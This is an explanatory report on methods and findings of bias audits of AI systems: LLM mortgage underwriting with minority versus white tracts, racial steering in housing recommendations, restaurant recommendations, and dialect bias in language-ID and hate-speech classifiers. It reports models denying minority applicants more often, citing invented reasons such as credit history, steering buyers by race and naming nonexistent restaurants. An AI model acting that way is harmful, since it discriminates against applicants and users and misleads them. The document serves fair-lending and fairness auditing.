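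|---|---|---|---|
| Denied with minority tract | 117 | 87 | 204 |
| Approved with minority tract | 10 | 159 | 169 |
| Total | 127 | 246 | 373 |

Let b be the number of applications denied only with the minority tract, 87 here, and c the number denied only with the white tract, 10 here. If the neighborhood made no systematic difference, b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

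which is 77² / 97, or 61. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

The New York result does not depend on the invented numbers. The totals fix b − c at 77 and limit b + c to at most 331. The statistic is therefore at least 17.9, far above the threshold, whichever applications changed.

The test measures only the imbalance between b and c. If changing the neighborhood turned 40 approvals into denials and 40 denials into approvals, the statistic would be zero, even though the neighborhood had changed 80 decisions. Auditors should therefore report b and c as well as the two denial rates.

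### Denial rates

Each model had 15 comparisons, one for each combination of five states and three groups. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The table shows the number of significant gaps when the prompt had no special instruction, then the average gap in percentage points under each of the four prompts.

| Model | Significant gaps (of 15) | No instruction | Obey fair lending law | Ignore the neighborhood | Act as a fair lending examiner |
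|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 13 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Three of the four models denied applications from minority tracts clearly more often than the same applications from white tracts. The 20.6-point gap for Hispanic tracts in New York is the largest in the study and is not typical. Even the 12-point average for Llama-3.1-8B is somewhat high, because it gives the 44 pairs from Black tracts in California the same weight as the 1,690 from Hispanic tracts there. Weighting by the number of pairs lowers the average to 10.4 points.

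Small samples also explain why some of the gaps were not significant. Qwen2.5-7B's 11.3-point gap for Black tracts in California was not significant because it was based on only those 44 pairs, while its 3.4-point gap for Asian tracts in the state was based on 1,207 pairs and was significant.

The gaps were generally larger for Black and Hispanic tracts than for Asian ones, and larger in New York than elsewhere for both Llama models. The prompt gave only the total minority percentage and did not name a group or a state, so these differences must come from the numbers in the files, not from greater prejudice against some groups or against New Yorkers. Asian-concentrated tracts needed to be only 30% Asian, so some may have had smaller minority shares. Applicants in some places may also have been closer to the point where a model switches from approval to denial.

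### Reasons for denial

When a model denied both versions of an application, it also tended to list more reasons for the minority version. This was true of all four models. The difference was largest for Mistral-7B, which had almost no gap in denials. In New York, it listed an average of 3.47 reasons with the Hispanic tract and 2.56 with the white one, although these averages come from at most 78 pairs.

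Some of the extra reasons had no basis in the file. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history for 52.6% of the minority versions from Black tracts in Georgia and 45.9% of the white versions, although the prompt contained no credit information. Insufficient collateral is a less clear case. Three models cited it more often for minority tracts, even though the ratio of the loan to the home's value was the same in both versions. However, a lender might reasonably care whether a home will keep its value, and the models may have treated the neighborhood as a clue to that.

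Mistral-7B chose "Other" as the reason for denial for 51.3% of the minority versions from Hispanic tracts in New York and 7.7% of the white versions. This is the least useful reason to receive, because the applicant can neither correct the problem nor dispute it. US rules require lenders to state specific reasons for a denial, and "Other" alone may not meet that standard.

The researchers compared the models' reasons with those the lender had recorded for the same application, to check whether the models were copying real underwriters. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on either. If the lender cited debt and credit history while the model cited debt, collateral and "Other", the similarity is 1/4. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.40, so the models did not copy underwriters closely. For three of the models, the match was slightly worse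 with the minority tract, by 0.008 to 0.023 on average, even though the lender had seen that version. This suggests that the extra reasons the models gave with the minority tract were mostly not the lender's. Research from the Minneapolis Fed that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that real lenders give insufficient collateral as a reason less often for applicants of color than for comparable white applicants, the reverse of what the models did. But that research compared applicants by their own race, not by neighborhood.

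### Instructions against bias

None of the three instructions reduced the gap in every model. Telling the model to act as a fair lending examiner widened the gap for both Llama models and Mistral-7B. Telling it to obey fair lending law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

The instruction to ignore the neighborhood worked better than the general finding suggests. It told the models that the minority percentage and other tract characteristics must not influence the decision. The gap fell in three models, by more than half for Llama-3.1-8B, and rose by only half a point in the fourth. Llama-3.1-8B still had a gap of 5.6 points, even though the instruction covered the only lines that differed between applications. The instruction also led that model to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in 10 of the 15 comparisons, which it had not done before.

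Two of the instructions made the reasons vaguer. With no instruction, "Other" was significantly more common for minority tracts in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. That number rose to 35 when the prompt mentioned fair lending law and to 29 when it gave the model the role of an examiner, but fell to 15 when it told the model to ignore the neighborhood. Qwen2.5-7B changed most. For Black tracts in Illinois, under the fair lending instruction, it gave fewer reasons for the minority version (4.39 against 5.21) but chose "Other" in 68.1% of denials, compared with 41.7% for the white version. An auditor who only counted reasons would have thought the instruction favored minority applicants.

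The results with these instructions are weaker evidence than the results without them. The researchers sent every prompt in one fixed format, which didn't match the format used to train three of the models. This mismatch can change how strongly a model's standing instructions affect its answers, and the researchers put the warnings against bias in those instructions.

### What the two lines can show

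The prompt stated the minority percentage, so the study tests how models respond to a described neighborhood rather than to a location alone. A lender with any concern for fair lending law would probably leave out that percentage and include an address or ZIP code instead. The gap could then be smaller or larger, depending on what the model associates with the place.

The income line may also have influenced the models. Matching kept the two tracts' incomes within 10% of each other, but they were rarely identical. If the white tracts were usually a little richer than the originals, the models may have reacted partly to income. Copying the original tract's income into both versions would have left the minority percentage as the only difference.

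The file also contained unusually little information, because HMDA records lack credit scores, savings and employment history. The prompt listed eight facts, but the loan's purpose and type were the same for everyone. Only six facts varied, and two of those described the neighborhood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model given so little information may give the neighborhood more weight than it would in a full application.

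Lenders had turned down every application in the sample. Applicants with strong finances would probably have been approved in either neighborhood, so the average gap among all applicants could well be smaller. The sample is still a sensible place to look for bias, because the neighborhood matters most when a decision is close. The original applications also all came from minority tracts. Moving applications from white tracts into minority ones would show whether the effect is the same size in the other direction.

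The models tested are small, and the three general-purpose ones date from 2024. Lenders are more likely to use larger commercial models. The study shows that a stated minority percentage can change a model's lending decisions, but the size of the gap can't be used to predict what a lender's system would do in late 2026.

### Audits that state the applicant's race

Earlier lending audits put race in the prompt directly. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, made 6,000 experimental applications from 1,000 real HMDA records, varying the applicant's race and credit score. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time, treated Black applicants worse than otherwise identical white ones. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals. This result is much better than the neighborhood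 audit's, but the two studies used different models, credit information and cues, any of which could explain the difference.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, also changed only the stated race of simulated applicants. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Cook and Kazinnik found larger differences than those in historical lending.

Stating the race makes the result easy to interpret, because the auditor knows which trait changed. It is also unrealistic for most lending and makes it obvious that race is at issue. A model that has learned to ignore the word "Black" in an application might still react to a ZIP code. To learn what a deployed system does, an auditor should therefore vary the information that the system receives. Stated race can serve as a comparison. If a model responds to an address but not to stated race, it becomes more likely that the model is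 reacting to income or some other trait of the place, although it may instead have recognized the test.

### When using a neighborhood counts as race discrimination

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race or another protected trait. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification, whatever the intention. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all lending, and the Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, so a mortgage lender must comply with both.

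A lender does not need to know an applicant's race to discriminate by race. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements ECOA, has long barred lenders from denying credit because of the race of other residents in the neighborhood. A lender that deliberately marked down homes in tracts with a high share of minority residents would break this rule even if the applicant were white.

An address or ZIP code is harder to classify because it is neutral on its face and can have legitimate uses. If a lender uses it as a stand-in for race, regulators still analyze this as intentional discrimination (Financial Services Perspectives, 2026). If a lender uses ZIP codes to predict losses, without considering race, and ends up rejecting more Black applicants, only a disparate impact claim would apply. Such claims became much harder to bring in 2026.

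A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, removed disparate impact, which lawyers call the "effects test", from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau argues that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids only intentional discrimination. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its own supervision and enforcement by the spring.

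The new rule applies until a court decides otherwise, but two lawsuits challenge it. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington in May. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The publication expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston on October 29, according to their lawyers' announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

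Disparate impact claims can still be brought over housing. The Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and the CFPB's rule does not affect them. Regulations from HUD, the federal housing department, set out a three-stage test. The complainant must first show that a practice causes a discriminatory effect. The lender or landlord must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need. If they do, the complainant can still win by showing that a less harmful practice would also serve that need.

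In January, HUD (2026) proposed to delete this test and leave the matter to the courts. Lehman (2026) notes in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that judges would then decide without HUD's guidance. In August, HUD proposed a further change for organizations that receive its funds. Among other things, it would end the ban on choosing sites for housing or other facilities in ways that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose. The public could comment until October 9, and HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

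The CFPB's rule does not change state law, which can be stricter than federal law. In September, 14 state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

These changes affect which audits carry legal weight. A comparison of approval rates between Black and white tracts is mainly evidence of disparate impact, so it now matters more for mortgages than for car loans or credit cards. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* points out that lenders may still run such comparisons for their own purposes. A paired test comes closer to showing disparate treatment, because the same applicant gets a different answer when only the neighborhood changes. But it doesn't show what the lender intended, and it is unclear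 how courts will apply a test of intent to an association in the model that nobody at the lender chose. A lender that keeps using the model after seeing such a result would find it harder to argue that the discrimination was unintentional.

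## Checking which neighborhoods and businesses models recommend

An auditor can test a chatbot's advice on where to live or eat by reversing the design of the loan experiment. The auditor varies the user's stated race, income or age in the prompt, keeps everything else the same, and uses census data to describe the places the model recommends. The auditor doesn't have to estimate anyone's race, because the user is invented. Census averages are enough because the audit examines what kind of neighborhood the model recommends to a user.

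### Steering and paired testing

Steering means directing people toward or away from neighborhoods according to their race or another protected characteristic. The US Fair Housing Act protects seven: race, color, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status. HUD's rules have long prohibited agents from exaggerating a neighborhood's drawbacks, leaving out its attractions or suggesting that a buyer would not feel comfortable there, when they do so because of the buyer's race. An agent can do all this without refusing a sale, so an individual home seeker can rarely detect it.

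Fair housing groups look for steering with paired tests. Two testers with similar finances and the same housing needs, for instance one Black and one white, approach the same agent. Each records which homes the agent offers and what the agent says. One pair proves little, because a home may have sold between visits, so the groups repeat the test with many agents.

*Racial steering in urban housing markets*, a review of 36 such audits from 1974 to 1987, found that steering was widespread in many cities. Agents steered through selective comments at least as much as through the homes they showed. The review could not reliably estimate a national rate because the places that reported results had unusually active enforcement. Later national tests suggest that the most blatant discrimination has become much rarer but steering remains common.

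The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, warns that chatbots that steer users toward only some neighborhoods may break fair housing law. Unlike a real estate agent, a chatbot has no license to lose. An auditor can run the same test on a chatbot thousands of times without worrying that a home has sold, but an auditor who counts only the places it names will miss any selective comments it makes about them.

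### GPT-4 and the opportunity index

The first large audit of this kind tested OpenAI's GPT-4, which the company has since replaced several times. An early version of the audit used 1,152 prompts about New York, Chicago and San Antonio (The Star, *AI can perpetuate racist bias in real estate, study finds*, 2024). In one prompt, a Black woman moving to New York with her family asked where to buy a house. For the published version, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (2024), Liu, So and colleagues used 168,000 prompts about renting and buying homes in the ten largest US cities where minorities together form a majority. They varied the user's race, gender, sexuality, family status and source of income.

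Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 recommended different neighborhoods to users of different races and tended to send minority users to areas with less opportunity. This steering was stronger in more segregated cities. When a user stated no race, the answers most resembled those for white users, a pattern the researchers call "default whiteness."

They measured opportunity with an index of seven census figures, which Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, set out in full:

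O = z(income) + z(rent) + z(home ownership) − z(poverty) − z(public assistance) − z(unemployment) − z(single mothers)

As before, z puts each figure on a common scale. A tract that is one standard deviation better than average on all seven figures gets a score of 7.

The index counts high rent as an advantage, although a renter on a fixed budget would see it as a disadvantage. It leaves out schools, crime and access to jobs, and most of its seven parts rise or fall with income, so it mainly measures how affluent an area is. In a city where Black neighborhoods are poorer, a model that recommends Black neighborhoods to Black users will also be recommending areas with lower opportunity scores, so racial steering and lower opportunity are not independent findings.

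### Seven models in four cities

In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), Samad, Lam and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance extended the audit to seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.1. They told each model to act as a real estate agent and suggest five ZIP codes to a buyer moving to New York, Chicago, Houston or Los Angeles. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race.

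The prompts had three levels of detail. The first gave only the buyer's race. The second added one of four sets of preferences, such as good schools, parks and a sense of safety for a family with small children, or nightlife and public transport. The third also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities and use them. With 20 runs of every combination, each model answered 2,880 prompts.

For each group of buyers, the researchers calculated how often a model recommended each ZIP code, then correlated that rate with the share of residents who belonged to the buyer's group. A positive correlation means the model recommended a ZIP code more often when more of the buyer's group lived there. The table shows how many correlations were statistically significant. Each cell covers 28 combinations of model and city.

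| Buyer | Race only | Preferences added | Priorities inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6 toward own group | 6 toward, 2 away | 5 toward |
| Hispanic | 5 toward, 1 away | 1 toward, 5 away | 1 toward, 4 away |
| White | 6 toward | 10 toward, 1 away | 10 toward |

Samad and colleagues report that adding preferences typically increased the number of models that steered. The number of significant correlations rose from 18 to 25, but the number showing steering toward the buyer's own group stayed at 17. White buyers got more recommendations in white areas, while models went from sending Hispanic buyers mostly toward Hispanic areas to sending them mostly away.

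The features buyers ask for could explain much of this pattern. A request for a garage, a yard and good schools may lead a model to recommend whiter ZIP codes regardless of who is asking. If a Hispanic buyer and a buyer of no stated race get the same list, the model hasn't steered either of them, even if the recommended areas have few Hispanic residents. The correlations in the table can't rule out this explanation, because Samad and colleagues tested each one against zero instead of against the correlation for other buyers.

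The study's maps of Chicago compare buyers directly. When a family wanted a quiet area with good schools, GPT-4o and Claude recommended mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side to Black buyers, many with low opportunity scores. They mainly recommended the North Side to other buyers with identical preferences. This is the study's clearest evidence of steering, since the preferences can't explain the difference. Outside Houston, the models usually didn't steer buyers who gave a budget and a maximum commute, perhaps because firm limits leave less for the models to infer.

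### What the correlations can miss

Adding preferences also gave the researchers more data, which makes weak correlations easier to detect. They ran each race-only prompt 20 times per city and model, but the four sets of preferences together gave 80 runs. Mistral Large's correlation for Black buyers in Los Angeles was high, at 0.90, but its p-value of 0.002 implies that it rests on only about eight ZIP codes. GPT-4o's correlation for Hispanic buyers there, at the most detailed prompt level, was only 0.28, but it was also significant because it covered about 70 ZIP codes.

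Given these small numbers, the calculation probably included only ZIP codes that the model had recommended at least once. If so, the method can miss the most extreme steering. Suppose a model gives every Black buyer the same five ZIP codes, whose populations average 80% Black, and every white buyer another five, which average 10% Black. All five ZIP codes in each list have the same recommendation rate, so a correlation can't be calculated for either group. Similarly, Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers to white buyers varied too little in some cities to produce a result.

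An auditor can avoid this by calculating the average composition of the places each group hears about:

exposure = Σ r_j × s_j

Here r_j is the share of a group's recommendations that go to ZIP code j, and s_j is the share of that ZIP code's residents who are Black. In the example, exposure is 80% for Black buyers and 10% for white buyers, a gap of 70 points. The measure also compares the two groups directly, as a paired test does.

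Some of the patterns found elsewhere reversed in Houston, so an audit of Chicago alone would have predicted its results poorly. Once the prompt included preferences, no model significantly favored ZIP codes with more Black residents for Black buyers, and two favored ZIP codes with fewer. Every significant correlation for Hispanic buyers was negative, even when the prompt gave only their race. At the most detailed level, some models recommended whiter ZIP codes to Black and Hispanic buyers as well as to white ones. Samad and colleagues suggest that rapid gentrification may have weakened the models' associations between race and place, but they did not test this.

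ZIP codes may also hide some steering, which is one form of the areal unit problem. A model could send Black and white buyers to different ends of the same ZIP code and still appear to treat them alike. The researchers chose ZIP codes because the data were available, but they acknowledge that people usually look for homes by neighborhood.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Steering could arise when a model generates places to suggest or when it chooses among them. Jung and colleagues tested only the choice by giving 16 models lists of 20 neighborhoods and asking for five. The users were Black or white and wanted to rent or buy in one of Liu and colleagues' ten cities. The table shows how much higher the average opportunity index of the recommended neighborhoods was for white users.

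| Model | White minus Black opportunity |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3.21 |

The gap favored white users in 15 of the 16 models and was close to zero in the smallest one. A gap of 3.21 equals nearly half a standard deviation on each of the seven census figures. Larger models within a family tended to have larger gaps, possibly because they encode more information about the neighborhoods. They also tended to give less racist answers on a standard questionnaire about racial attitudes, so an auditor relying on the questionnaire would have picked models with larger gaps as the safest.

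Newer models gave a very different result with real apartment listings. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 requests from invented renters in New York, each with 120 listings that showed the rent, bedrooms and commute. Some requests carried a white-sounding or Black-sounding name, and others mentioned a housing voucher, a public subsidy for rent. Lo compared the recommendations with those for requests that had neither a name nor a voucher. After correction for multiple testing, one of 48 comparisons of cost and quality showed a significant difference, and none of 105 comparisons of the recommended apartments' census tracts did.

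Lo points out that the models had to choose from a fixed list, and that earlier audits found steering when models could choose where to look. But Jung and colleagues found steering with a fixed list of neighborhoods too, so a fixed list isn't enough to prevent it. It may matter more that Lo's models were newer, that the listings gave them rents and commutes to compare, and that Lo used names, which Tonneau and colleagues found to be a much weaker cue than a stated race.

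The listings also limited how much the model could steer renters. Recommended apartments were in tracts with a median household income of about $158,000 and a non-white share of 38%, compared with about $82,000 and 76% for the typical New York tract. A model can't send Black renters to poorer, mostly Black areas if the list contains few apartments there. Lo proposes comparing recommendations for the same renters from a fixed list, from a list the model retrieves itself, and in response to an open question. If the gap appeared only with the open question, developers could reduce steering by controlling the search instead of the model.

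### Invented and overlooked restaurants

Recommendations also affect businesses. A restaurant that no chatbot mentions may lose customers without its owner knowing why. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, sent nearly one million restaurant queries to five models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The queries covered 304 neighborhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. In each neighborhood, 320 invented users asked for ten restaurants within 5 kilometers. There was one user for each combination of five income levels, eight age groups, two sexes and four kinds of visitor, from local resident to tourist.

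On average, 31.1% of the restaurant names matched no real restaurant nearby. The rate was lower for the newest models, GPT-6 Luna (24.3%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (23.5%), than for GPT-4o-mini (35.2%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (31.7%). Web search significantly reduced GPT-6 Luna's rate in only two of the five cities, and largely the same neighborhoods had high rates with and without it (r = 0.88).

Some of the names counted as invented may belong to real restaurants. The main database dates from 2024, so a restaurant that opened later would count as invented, as would a real one more than about 10 kilometers away. Adding Yelp listings from 2026 hardly changed which neighborhoods had the highest rates of invented names (r = 0.986), but that correlation doesn't show whether the overall rate fell. The measure also counts each name once per neighborhood, so if models repeat real names more often than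 invented ones, the share of invented names that users see will be lower than 31.1%.

The models also did not mention 94.2% of the real restaurants to any user. Some of these omissions were unavoidable, because a circle with a 5-kilometer radius covers more land than Manhattan and contains too many restaurants to list. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a fixed list of 100 real restaurants for each neighborhood. The models then invented almost no restaurants, but the average model still never recommended 41.5% of the listed restaurants to any of the 320 users.

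Choosing ten of the 100 restaurants at random for each user would leave out practically none of them. Recommending the same ten to everyone, as a food critic with firm opinions might, would leave out 90, which is more than these models did. Leaving restaurants out is a concern if it has little to do with quality, as the evidence suggests. A restaurant with one standard deviation more Yelp reviews had 39% higher odds of being recommended, while an average rating one standard deviation higher raised the odds by only 2%.

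Customers can't easily avoid the problem by switching chatbots, because all five models omitted the same 18.8% of the restaurants on the fixed lists, about nine times the proportion expected if their omissions were unrelated.

Chen, Weng and Moro also estimated that if 10% of restaurant visits followed the models' advice, each independent restaurant would gain about $14,000 a year and a McDonald's would lose about $42,000. The direction is plausible, but the amounts depend on the invented user profiles. The calculation weights all 320 equally, so a quarter of the diners are tourists and an eighth are children.

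### Which area trait predicts failure

The researchers fitted regressions with seven area traits to find out which neighborhoods the models served worst. The table shows the standardized coefficients for each trait, with the other traits held constant. Coefficients in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| Neighborhood trait | Invented restaurants | Never mentioned, open question | Never chosen, fixed list |
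|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant visits | −0.098 | −0.009 | (−0.007) |
| Yelp reviews | −0.029 | −0.004 | −0.016 |
| Share of graduates | −0.053 | (−0.001) | +0.009 |
| Median income | +0.044 | (−0.001) | (+0.002) |
| Population density | −0.013 | −0.005 | +0.019 |
| Share walking to work | +0.018 | (−0.001) | +0.008 |
| Mix of incomes | (−0.001) | +0.003 | (0.000) |

Models invent less often in neighborhoods with a larger share of graduates, but more often in those with higher median incomes. An auditor who reported only the education result would conclude that models serve disadvantaged neighborhoods worse, the opposite of what the income result suggests. Because education and income usually rise together, a simple comparison of privileged and disadvantaged areas could miss both effects. In a neighborhood one standard deviation above average on both, the two effects nearly cancel (−0.053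 + 0.044 = −0.009).

The results also depend on which outcome an audit measures. In denser neighborhoods, models invented fewer restaurants but omitted more of the real ones on the fixed lists. Chen, Weng and Moro suggest that affluent, walkable areas have more small restaurants with little online presence, which would explain the income result, but they did not test this.

Neighborhood traits also describe the restaurants only loosely, because the census figures cover the named neighborhood while the restaurants come from the whole circle around its center. A rich neighborhood and a poor one 2 kilometers apart share most of their restaurants. Because of this overlap, the 286 neighborhoods in the regressions are not independent, and the effects may be less certain than their p-values suggest.

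The seven traits don't include racial composition, and the prompts don't include the users' race, so the study can't show whether models neglect restaurants in Black neighborhoods or treat Black diners differently. Income and education would be poor substitutes for race, since the study found opposite results for the two.

### Personalization or bias

With the fixed lists, any difference in recommendations between users must come from the user description. Customers spent more than twice as much per transaction at the restaurants suggested to users earning over $200,000 as at those suggested to users earning under $25,000. Tourists got more expensive suggestions than residents with the same income. Women got slightly cheaper and less popular restaurants than men.

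Some of this difference may be good service, because a person with little money probably doesn't want an expensive dinner. To separate service from bias, Chen, Weng and Moro added the same budget to every prompt, between $35 and $45 per person depending on the city. About 80% of the restaurants had typical transactions within that budget. If income had mattered only as a clue to what users could afford, the budget should have removed its effect. But 8 of the 13 significant differences between groups remained, and the richest users still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per transaction than the poorest users got.

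The test is a good idea, but it doesn't fully separate the two, because a budget is only a limit and someone who earns $20,000 may still prefer to spend less than $45. The $12.10 difference that remained between the oldest and youngest users is even harder to call bias, because the youngest were children. The published comparison also covers only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the study. A stronger test would combine every income level with several budgets and state whether the user wants to spend the full amount. If income still changed the recommendations, the model would be applying a stereotype about spending even though the user had already corrected it.

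Personalization can also be useful in housing, since some Black buyers want to live in a Black neighborhood, and a recent immigrant may want to be near shops and a place of worship that serve their community. But the buyers in these audits stated their race and did not ask to live among people of the same race. A model that infers this wish from race treats a group average, or a stereotype, as a personal request. In restaurant recommendations, that may lead to a worse meal, but in housing it can affect schooling and wealth for years, and the law forbids it.

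The quality of the recommendations also provides some evidence. Lo calls an apartment dominated if another on the same list is cheaper, has a shorter commute and has at least as many bedrooms. A model that offers one group more dominated apartments is serving that group worse by the renter's own criteria. A voucher, however, is a good reason to change the list. When the renter had a voucher, Claude Opus 5 recommended apartments that were $27.60 a month cheaper, relative to the best available, which looks more like a sensible adjustment than harm. This was the only significant result among Lo's 48 comparisons, and it needs replication.

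Equal quality doesn't rule out steering, however. If a model sent Black and white renters to equally cheap and convenient apartments in different parts of the city, Lo's measure wouldn't detect the difference, but a fair housing tester would. An auditor of housing advice should measure both the quality of the homes and the racial makeup of the areas. The auditor should also state a preference in the prompt, such as wanting to see every suitable area regardless of who lives there, so that any remaining difference can't be explained as serving the user's wishes.

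All these audits used invented users, but real ones could provide the most direct evidence. Researchers could show home seekers a tailored list and a wider one, in random order, and record which homes they choose to visit. If people often chose homes the tailored list left out, the tailoring would have narrowed their options without serving them. Even if Black and white users preferred different areas on average, the results would show how many people in each group did not share the preference implied by their tailored list.

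## Tracing text to the places where it was written

The recommendation audits used invented users, so the auditors knew each user's race. For text by real people, an auditor may know only where it came from, such as a tweet's coordinates or a school newspaper's address. The auditor can group the text by the census demographics of these places and test whether a language tool works equally well on each group.

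### From coordinates to a dialect

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used this approach to collect African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Not all Black Americans speak it, and some of its speakers are not Black. From an archive of 16 billion tweets sent in 2013, they kept 90 million whose coordinates fell within a US census block group. To capture casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and tweets from users with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

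For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up the white, Black, Hispanic and Asian shares of the block group's population in the American Community Survey, then averaged these shares over all of a user's tweets. Someone who posted three times from a block group that is 80% Black and once from one that is 20% Black would get a Black share of 65%. The researchers treat these averages as a rough guide to the author and the neighborhood. Reading them as the probability that the author belongs to each group would require much stronger assumptions and risk the ecological fallacy.

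The next step links the shares to words. A statistical model assigns every word of every tweet to one of four "topics", one for each group. It goes through the collection 300 times, and each time it draws a new topic for each word with probability

P(topic k) ∝ (N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α π_uk) / (N_m + α)

N_wk is the number of times this word currently has topic k in the collection, and N_k is the total number of words with that topic. N_mk is the number of words in the same tweet with topic k, and N_m is the number with any topic. All four counts leave out the word being drawn. π_uk is the user's average share for group k, V is the size of the vocabulary, and β is a smoothing constant. The researchers set α, which controls the influence of the neighborhood, to 10.

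Suppose a user's shares are 60% Black, 30% white, 5% Hispanic and 5% Asian, and seven of the eight words in a tweet have been assigned topics, five to the Black topic and two to the white one. The second fraction is then (5 + 6)/17 for the Black topic and (2 + 3)/17 for the white one. If the eighth word is four times as common in the Black topic as in the white one, the odds are 4 × 11/5, or 8.8 to 1, for the Black topic. The neighborhood counts for as much as ten words, about the length of an average tweet, so someone in a mostly Black area can still write a tweet that the model assigns mostly to the white topic.

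For three of the groups, users' topic shares correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with the composition of the areas they posted from. The correlation was only 0.29 for the Asian topic, because it had become a catch-all for foreign languages. The researchers therefore built only two sets of tweets. The Black-aligned set has 830,000 tweets by users with a Black topic share of at least 80% and a combined Hispanic and Asian share below 5%. The white-aligned set, built the same way, has 7.3 million tweets.

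The model had no information about grammar, so known features of AAE are a fair test of its results. The habitual "be" ("I be tripping") was about 12 times as common in the Black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones. Of 31 spellings that earlier research had linked to AAE pronunciation, 30 fit the Black topic, and the exception, "brotha", seems to have passed into general use. This is good evidence that the method finds the dialect, but it is little help in estimating how many of the writers are Black.

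### Tweets mistaken for a foreign language

Analysts of social media often begin by discarding posts that aren't in English. Blodgett and colleagues found that langid.py, a popular program for identifying languages, classified 13.2% of Black-aligned tweets as non-English, compared with 7.6% of white-aligned ones. They read 300 tweets that this program or Twitter's system had labeled non-English, and only three were clearly in another language. A program that analyzes sentence structure had a larger gap, correctly identifying 64% of the grammatical relations they checked in Black-aligned tweets and 80% in white-aligned ones.

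The language of short texts is harder to identify, and the two sets differ in length. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) therefore compares tweets of similar length, using 20,000 in all. The table shows the percentage of tweets that each system recognized as English in May 2017, except for Twitter's labels, which date from 2013.

| System | Black-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | Black-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
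|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 99.8 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 98.0 | 99.6 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 98.5 | 95.1 |

For most systems, the gap nearly disappears in longer tweets, but length does not explain it. Short tweets matter because they make up 41.7% of the Black-aligned messages. An analyst who used Twitter's labels to measure opinion would have lost 46% of the short Black-aligned tweets and 26% of the short white-aligned ones.

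Blodgett and colleagues largely fixed this problem by combining langid.py with their own model. They classified a tweet as English, even if langid.py had not, when its words strongly matched their model's Black, white or Hispanic topics. On new tweets from 2014, this raised the share of strongly Black-aligned messages recognized as English from 80.1% to 99.5%.

### Hate speech classifiers

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained a classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labeled for abuse, then ran the classifiers on Black- and white-aligned tweets. One classifier labeled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets as offensive. Another labeled 17.8% and 8.0%, respectively, as abusive. In nine of 11 comparisons, the classifiers gave a negative label significantly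 more often to Black-aligned tweets.

Nobody had judged whether the tweets were abusive, so these percentages are not error rates. Black-aligned tweets might contain more of the words that classifiers flag. Davidson and colleagues checked this by comparing only tweets that contained the same insult or racial term. Most of the gaps shrank but remained, and a few reversed. A harder problem is that the same words may lead the topic model to count a tweet as Black-aligned and lead a classifier to flag it, so part of the gap could come from how the tweets were selected.

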